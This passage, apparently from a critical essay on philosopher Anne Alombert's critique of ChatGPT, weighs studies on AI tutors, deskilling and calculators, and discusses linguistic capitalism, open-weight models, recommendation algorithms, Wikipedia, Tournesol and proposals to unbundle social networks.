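In a comment on the study, Stankovic and colleagues criticised its small sample, its analysis of brain signals and inconsistencies in its reported results, and recommended a more cautious reading. Alombert was less cautious at first. In the *Cahiers* article, she relied on a press summary and wrote of "cerebral atrophy" and of a very difficult return to normal brain activity. Atrophy is the wasting away of tissue, which electrodes on the scalp cannot show after a few essays. Kosmyna and colleagues had asked journalists not to write of brain damage. In *La bêtise artificielle* (2025), the announcement of a talk that November, Alombert still stated without qualification that simulating people's ability to write, speak and create leads to its proletarianisation, the loss of a skill to a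 machine. By June 2026 she granted that the study might not be representative, though she kept its conclusion about dependence.

Another writing experiment suggests the opposite. In *Learning Not Cheating* (2025), Lira and colleagues had people practise writing cover letters, some with an AI tool and some alone, and then tested everyone without the tool. The people who had practised with AI improved more, although they had spent less time and typed less. In a second experiment, people who only saw a finished letter by the AI, and could not edit it, improved as much as those who had used the tool, apparently because they had learned from a good example.

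This result contradicts the general claim that people learn to write less well when a machine does part of the writing, but it does not show whether the claim holds for the kind of writing Alombert cares about. A cover letter follows conventions that the writer can copy from an example, and a good one may contain little that only its author could have written. A condolence letter or a philosophy essay would be a harder test because it depends more on what its author thinks or feels.

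### Tutors in schools and universities

Three randomised trials from 2026 tested AI tutors, programs meant to teach pupils rather than do the work for them. *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone...* (Google DeepMind, June 2026) reported on eight weeks of lessons in which teachers used Google's Gemini tutor with their classes. Mathematics scores rose by 0.26 standard deviations, which on a bell-shaped curve would lift a pupil from the middle of the class to about 60th place out of 100, counting from the bottom. The company put the gain at more than a year of typical progress. It was testing its own product, so an independent replication would be useful.

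Oreopoulos and Low (August 2026) found much less in *One Click Away*. In 18 middle schools in Tennessee, pupils who used the exercise site Khan Academy with an AI tutor made small gains, similar to those of pupils who used it without one. The pupils seldom opened the tutor, so the trial shows more about how hard it is to get children to use an AI tutor than about how it affects them.

*The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring...* (Liu and colleagues, October 2026) compared sections of the same course at a US university, with 30 instructors taking part. Students with access to a tutor had final grades 0.37 standard deviations lower. On the same bell-shaped curve, a student at the 50th percentile would drop to about the 36th. This is evidence against assuming that a program is safe because it is called a tutor. The effect is larger than the one in Sierra Leone and in the opposite direction.

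Teachers led the sessions in Sierra Leone, but the trials also differed in the students' ages, the country, the program and the alternative that students had without it, so comparing them cannot isolate the teachers' effect. Alombert would probably attribute the difference to the teachers, since she opposes replacing teachers with personalised applications.

The wider research is also limited. *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning? The Answer Isn't So Simple* (Education Week, November 2026) reports on a Stanford review of 1,686 papers, only 52 of which could test cause and effect. Students generally learned more when AI gave them explanations or practice than when it did the work for them, which agrees with Alombert's argument and with the Turkish experiment. However, neither use helped consistently.

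Nearly all these experiments are about people who are still learning. Alombert also speaks of losing abilities that people already have, and the clearest evidence for that comes from medicine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors in Poland who had begun using an AI program that marks possible growths during bowel examinations. In examinations done without the program, the doctors found growths that can turn into cancer in 28.4% of patients before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. The study was not randomised, so other changes in the clinics or the patients may explain part of the drop. Spotting growths on a screen is also very different from writing. Still, if doctors who have done thousands of examinations can lose some of their skill within months, Alombert is right to worry about adults as well as schoolchildren.

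### The objection from calculators

People have had similar worries about earlier technologies. Plato's Thamous worried about writing, and in the 1970s many parents feared that calculators would make children forget their arithmetic. Schools eventually adopted calculators and continued to teach mathematics.

*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) combined the results of 79 studies to examine the fear that calculators weaken pupils' basic skills. In almost every school year, average pupils who used calculators alongside normal lessons got better at working with pencil and paper. The exception was fourth grade, at about age nine or ten, when long use seemed to hold back basic skills. The general fear was therefore wrong, but the fourth-grade result fits Alombert's advice that children should first learn to do things by hand.

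Calculators are also an imperfect comparison for chatbots. A pupil using a calculator to find how much paint a room needs still has to work out which lengths to multiply, while a chatbot can do that too from a photograph of the question. The good record of calculators is therefore reassuring about chatbots only where students still do a comparable share of the thinking.

The fear that writing would weaken memory was partly right. Few people in literate societies can recite a long epic from memory, as some oral poets could. Hardly anyone regrets this loss, because writing gave them libraries in return.

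Alombert replies that she never claimed otherwise, since a *pharmakon*, which is both remedy and poison, always takes something from the ability it adds to. This is a useful answer to advertisers, who mention only what their product adds. But it fits any result, because better results among pupils with an AI tutor can be credited to the remedy and worse ones blamed on the poison. A school therefore can't use the principle to decide whether to buy the tutor.

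The answer depends on how much people lose, who loses it and how they use the program. Alombert concedes in the 2026 conversation that chatbots may help people who struggle with a language or with the formal style that an office expects. She adds that these people may become dependent on them, and that not everyone can afford the best version. In Sierra Leone the stronger pupils gained most, which suggests that even a successful tutor can widen the gap between pupils. Most of the evidence favours programs that leave the work to the learner, though people can also learn by reading a good example, as they did with the cover letters.

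There is very little evidence on the size of the loss in writing. To test it properly, researchers would spend several years following pupils who draft with a chatbot and pupils who draft alone. They would then ask both groups to write, without a chatbot, about something they had lived through, addressed to a reader of their choice.

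## Who gains power over language, and what does she propose instead?

People can decide how much of their writing to leave to a chatbot, but they have no say in how it works. Alombert makes this a political complaint in the February 2025 essay, arguing that OpenAI built ChatGPT from people's private data and a culture that everyone had helped to make. The company keeps its models closed, and a year after ChatGPT's launch its estimated value was more than 80 billion dollars. Alombert calls users passive consumers because they type requests and receive texts but can neither understand the mechanism nor act on it.

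The economic part of this argument comes from *Le capital que je ne suis pas !* (2024), her book with the economist Gaël Giraud. The title ("The capital that I am not!") is a protest against treating people as capital, meaning wealth that earns its owner an income. In the essay, Alombert cites the book for the claim that ChatGPT turns collective culture into capital. A company copies texts by many people, from novelists to strangers answering questions on a forum, then trains a model on them and charges for access. The writers get no share of the income and no vote on how the company uses their work.

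Copying a text doesn't use it up, though. A recipe on a cooking forum is still there after ten companies have trained on it. The Conseil national du numérique's *Cultiver la richesse des réseaux* (2024) explains that the public loses out when the owners of texts react by restricting access. The council wrote it after Alombert and two colleagues gave evidence to a national conference on the news media. Reddit and Twitter had put high prices on automated access to their posts, and some publishers had shut AI companies out. Researchers and small developers lost access too, while rich American companies could pay or wait for the courts to decide.

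The council also raised a difficulty for the book's argument, which is that nobody could tell how much of a model's quality came from the texts and how much from computing power or design. It proposed that an independent body measure this, and that publishers suspend their refusals in the meantime in return for guarantees. The companies clearly profit from common culture, but without such measurements nobody can say how much of their profit they owe to it.

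### Linguistic capitalism

Frédéric Kaplan, a digital humanities researcher in Lausanne, introduced the term "linguistic capitalism" in 2011 for making money from words, using Google as his example. Google auctions the advertising space beside its search results word by word, and a plumber who wants customers bids for "plumber". Google therefore gains when people write words that advertisers want, so it has a reason to correct their spelling and complete their sentences.

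Kaplan has since extended the idea to chatbots in a short book, *Dealers de mots*, which Guillaud (2026) reviewed in *Dans le capitalisme des mots*. Kaplan now measures a company's linguistic capital by the total length of the texts that only it can use. By this measure, a company gains an advantage from private stocks of text, such as the more than 40 million books Google has scanned, but not from the open web, which its rivals can also copy. OpenAI had no such stock and started by harvesting the web.

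Alombert uses the term sparingly. In her abstract for the 2024 conference at Université Paris 8, where Kaplan also spoke, she wrote that digital writing produces predictions that serve "linguistic capitalism". She doesn't use the phrase in her 2025 essay, which focuses less on the price of words than on who gets to write, interpret and judge them. Kaplan's account would still help her, because it explains why a culture that anyone can copy might enrich only a few companies.

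### Open models and closed companies

Alombert describes the companies as "quasi-monopolistic". In November 2026 Artificial Analysis, which tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Neon third, behind models from Anthropic and OpenAI (*Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*). A few American companies therefore lead, but they compete fiercely with one another.

They also have competitors who give their models away. The makers of an open-weight model publish its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, so that anyone can download it. Most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they trail the leading models by some months, a gap Sebastian Raschka examined in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). In early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was ahead of the other open-weight models.

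Open weights address part of Alombert's complaint. A newspaper with suitable computers can run an open-weight model without sending its drafts to the maker, train it further on its own archive, and keep using it if the maker later stops sharing the weights. Its staff can then do more than type requests and receive texts.

However, the weights don't come with the texts used to train them, and Kaplan points out that companies never publish the most important training collections. The maker also still decides what the model learns. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks before it trained Kimi K3.1 Pro, and The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Removing the material was probably wise, but the people who download the model had no part in the decision.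 A company could remove political material in the same way.

Training a leading model also takes more computing power than any newspaper could afford, and even Moonshot depends on chips that it doesn't control. In November 2026 the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. According to unnamed sources in The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026), Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to those chips entirely. Companies are also under no obligation to keep publishing their models' weights. Alibaba launched Qwen4-Max that same month without releasing its weights, according to Bloomberg's *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*.

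Alombert is right that a few companies decide how the most capable models are made, but she is wrong if she means that everyone else must use those models on the companies' terms.

### How false stories spread

The same companies, or others like them, often decide which texts people see. In her March 2024 note for the Conseil national du numérique, *De la recommandation algorithmique privée aux pratiques citoyennes et contributives*, Alombert argues that generated text does the most damage to democracy at this point.

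On the early web, people followed links from one site to another, whereas on today's social networks a recommendation algorithm chooses what comes next, favouring whatever has kept people watching or made them react. A handful of companies decide what is visible, although the networks look equal and open because anyone can publish. Alombert says TikTok's algorithm relies mainly on how long someone spends on a video and whether it brings them back.

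Suppose someone wants a town to believe that a factory has poisoned its river. A chatbot writes 5,000 posts, each in a different voice, whether or not the story is true. Fake accounts publish them and click on one another's posts. The recommendation algorithm counts the clicks as a sign of popularity and shows the story to real people. Some of them reply angrily that it is false, and the algorithm may count their replies as further interest. Alombert also fears that once readers know any text may be generated, they may start to doubt true reports as well.

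Each step is plausible, but most of her examples are older than ChatGPT. She mentions the data of 87 million Americans that Cambridge Analytica took from Facebook for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign, and the thousands of fake Twitter accounts behind Éric Zemmour's 2022 campaign for the French presidency. Neither operation used a language model. Generated text makes such campaigns cheaper, but they still depend on an algorithm that promotes posts that get clicks. The council's contribution of February 2024 accordingly treats the promotion of harmful posts as a bigger problem than their creation.

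She also relies on a figure from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, which attributed 69% of climate-sceptic content on social networks to ten publishers. She says automatic recommendation caused this concentration, but the figure doesn't establish that, since the publishers may already have had large audiences. The general worry extends well beyond philosophers. In July 2026, an inquiry committee of the French Sénat (2026) warned of foreign and domestic manipulation that exploits how these algorithms work.

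### Wikipedia and Tournesol

Alombert blames all of this on the companies' business models and design choices, not on digital technology itself. She offers two existing websites as evidence that other choices are possible. She calls them contributory technologies because their users write, judge and deliberate, and the algorithms assist them.

Alombert contrasts ChatGPT with Wikipedia. If someone changes the date of a battle in a Wikipedia article, other editors can see the change, ask for a source, argue about it on a public page and reverse it. She argues that readers trust the result because people with different views have checked it under rules that everyone can read. The article also stays open to new interpretations. A chatbot can give the same date in a better sentence, but its answer has not been through this public debate.

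This contrast works well for certified knowledge but less well for singular expression, the writing that carries one person's memory and style. Wikipedia forbids contributors to publish their own research and asks them to write in a neutral tone. If an editor described the battle as her grandfather remembered it, other editors would soon delete her paragraph. Alombert admits that Wikipedia has many problems, but this one matters particularly to her because Wikipedia removes the kind of writing she wants to protect.

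Her other example is Tournesol, a collaborative video recommendation platform run by an association of the same name. Contributors compare videos they have watched, two at a time, on published criteria such as how clear and reliable the information is and how important the subject is. A program calculates scores from these comparisons and combines them across contributors. An optional browser extension shows the recommendations on YouTube's pages.

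In a hypothetical case, one video on nuclear power has two million views and an average score of 3 out of 10 from its judges, while another has 4,000 views and a score of 7. An algorithm that counts views would rank the first video higher, while one that uses the judgements would rank the second higher. Alombert expects video makers to take more risks if judgements determine the ranking, because they would no longer have to copy the formats that attract clicks.

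Judgements can be faked too. If 20 honest contributors give the first video 3 out of 10 and someone adds 50 fake accounts that give it 10, the average rises to 8 and the video goes back to the top. So Tournesol has to limit each account's influence and give more weight to accounts it has reason to trust. Its president, the mathematician Lê Nguyen Hoang, named further problems at the 2024 conference, including that participants are unrepresentative and the question of how much experts' opinions should count. Alombert's phrase "the judgements of citizens" doesn't reflect either of these problems.

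### What she asks of lawmakers

YouTube's owner has no reason to welcome Tournesol, so in the March 2024 note Alombert asks governments to force large social networks to undergo *dégroupage*, or unbundling. A network such as TikTok combines several services, including storage, messaging, moderation and recommendation. Under unbundling, it would have to let other organisations provide some of these services, and each user would choose a provider. A jazz lover could ask for recommendations from musicians, and a newspaper's readers could ask for a feed selected by its journalists.

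Her model is the telephone network. French regulators made France Télécom let competitors use the copper lines that ran into people's homes, so that customers could choose a provider. Alombert would let the social networks charge for access, on fair terms set by an independent authority under court supervision. She also wants public funding for research on contributory recommendation, and financial penalties for business models that depend on users' data.

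Her best argument is legal. Social networks say they are not publishers and so are not responsible for what people post. If that is true, she replies, they have no right to impose an editorial line through their algorithms. The companies might answer that ranking posts isn't the same as endorsing them, but they would find it hard to explain why only they should do the ranking.

The council's February contribution proposes milder steps toward full unbundling. A network could offer several feeds, as Bluesky does. The law could protect browser extensions like Tournesol's, which the platforms' terms of use currently restrict. Outside programs could sit between the network and the user, or developers could build entire applications for reading the network. The council noted that X had fewer than 100 French-speaking moderators, so a small company might well do better. It also warned that all this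 would depend on advertising, subscriptions or unpaid work.

Lawmakers have taken up the problem more readily than her solution. Alombert signed a collective appeal to open the networks, published by AI Forensics, and in March 2026 she was still discussing legal and technical tools for more varied recommendations, according to the Digital Writing Research Laboratory's *A discussion with Anne Alombert*. In May, French deputy Midy's *Proposition de loi visant à garantir le respect de l’expression pluraliste* (2026) proposed extending the rules on political balance in broadcasting to the posts that networks recommend. The broadcasting regulator would receive data on what users see and could punish companies that broke the rules. Networks would still control their algorithms, whereas Alombert wants users to be able to replace them.

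Australia took a different approach on 25 November 2026, when its parliament passed a law requiring networks to let users switch off personalised algorithms, with fines of up to 5% of worldwide turnover (Garoscio, 2026, *Australie : une loi impose la désactivation des algorithmes personnalisés*). While the government was preparing the law, three researchers objected that an off switch gives people little control. As Guillaud (2026) summarises their point in *L’interrupteur algorithmique, une fausse bonne idée ?*, users must choose between a bad selection and a flood of posts. Alombert's plan is better in this respect because it would give them other selections.

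### Could volunteers compete?

Many people probably wouldn't use those other selections. YouTube employs large teams and learns from the behaviour of an enormous audience, while Tournesol relies on people who rate videos in their spare time. Alombert doesn't say in the note or the essay how many people use Tournesol, but the number matters because a recommendation system with few raters will have no ratings for most videos.

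She answers that unbundling would let such a system work inside the existing networks, where the videos and viewers already are, so it needn't replace YouTube. Universities, newspapers and associations could run their own systems, so volunteers wouldn't have to do everything. People who prefer TikTok's algorithm could keep it. She compares the choice to buying the conservative Le Figaro or the left-wing L'Humanité. Readers of either paper know who selected the news, and they can read both.

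This makes the plan realistic, but it weakens her claim that the new recommenders would have no interest in capturing attention. She lists political parties among the groups that could run a recommender, then argues that the people voting on content are not candidates for power. A party would have a strong reason to recommend whatever made its supporters angry. Users would at least know that the party had chosen the content, whereas now they don't know who chooses what they see.

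### The case for refusing AI

Other critics reject the kind of distinction Alombert draws between a technology and its owners. The engineer and essayist Lefebvre doesn't discuss her in *« ChatGPT, c’est juste un outil ! »* (June 2025), but his argument applies to her position. He contrasts driving in a nail, which involves a hammer, a nail and a plank, with a request to ChatGPT, which uses data centres, power stations, mines and telecommunications networks, and relies on people in poorer countries who label data for a few cents. Lefebvre concludes that ChatGPT is a system and not a tool, and that nobody can adopt the useful part and leave the rest.

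He adds that a society can lose the ability to refuse a technology. Cars led to roads and suburbs, whose residents then needed cars. Similarly, universities now teach students to use chatbots because employers will expect it, which helps make chatbots necessary for graduates.

In the Le Monde op-ed *L’intelligence artificielle accélère le désastre écologique, renforce les injustices* (Hiatus, 2025), the Hiatus coalition, which includes the digital-rights group La Quadrature du Net, demanded democratic control of AI and drastic limits on its use, though not a total ban. Félix Tréguer, a member of La Quadrature du Net, had been blunter at Alombert's conference in 2024, where he argued that efforts to make AI more transparent or frugal mainly make it more acceptable to the public, and called for refusing the whole "paradigm".

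Alombert agrees with much of this. She doesn't think tools are neutral, and she also opposes the race for general AI as unsustainable. Hiatus, for its part, leaves room for particular uses that serve the public. A speaker from La Quadrature du Net told a committee of the Assemblée nationale that replacing American owners with French ones would not help unless the underlying model changed, and Alombert could have made the same argument. The disagreement is over what to do with the technology in the meantime. Alombert wants to transform it, and she can point to Wikipedia, which runs on the same internet as Facebook but isn't funded by advertising.

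But Wikipedia shows that people can organise digital writing differently. Its example may not apply to large language models, which need far more computing power and produce text that nobody has written. So Lefebvre's objection is much stronger against a public or cooperative ChatGPT than against Tournesol.

### Recommendation or writing?

Alombert's critique of ChatGPT is about who writes texts, but her proposals mostly concern which texts people see. Better video recommendations do not give a pupil more practice at writing if a chatbot writes his essay. Tournesol could help indirectly by finding readers for unusual work, which would give people a reason to produce it.

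Chatbots are also taking over some of the recommending. France's telecoms regulator, Arcep (2026), describes them as a new way into the internet that gives people less direct access to sources, because the program selects information, rephrases it and gives a single answer. Someone who asks a chatbot about the poisoned river may never see a feed. The council anticipated this in February 2024 and called for open connections between chatbots and social networks, since some companies own both and could close them off together. Open connections would extend unbundling to chatbots, but the chatbots would still write the answers.

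For writing, Alombert offers a principle from Stiegler, who wanted algorithms that assist interpretation and deliberation. A program based on it might ask a writer what she meant, find a passage that contradicts her, or show her how other people had read her draft, and leave her to write the sentences. The chatbot that gave Turkish pupils hints in mathematics worked similarly. Neither the note nor the essay describes such a program for writing, although it would answer Alombert's complaint about ChatGPT more directly than Wikipedia or Tournesol does.
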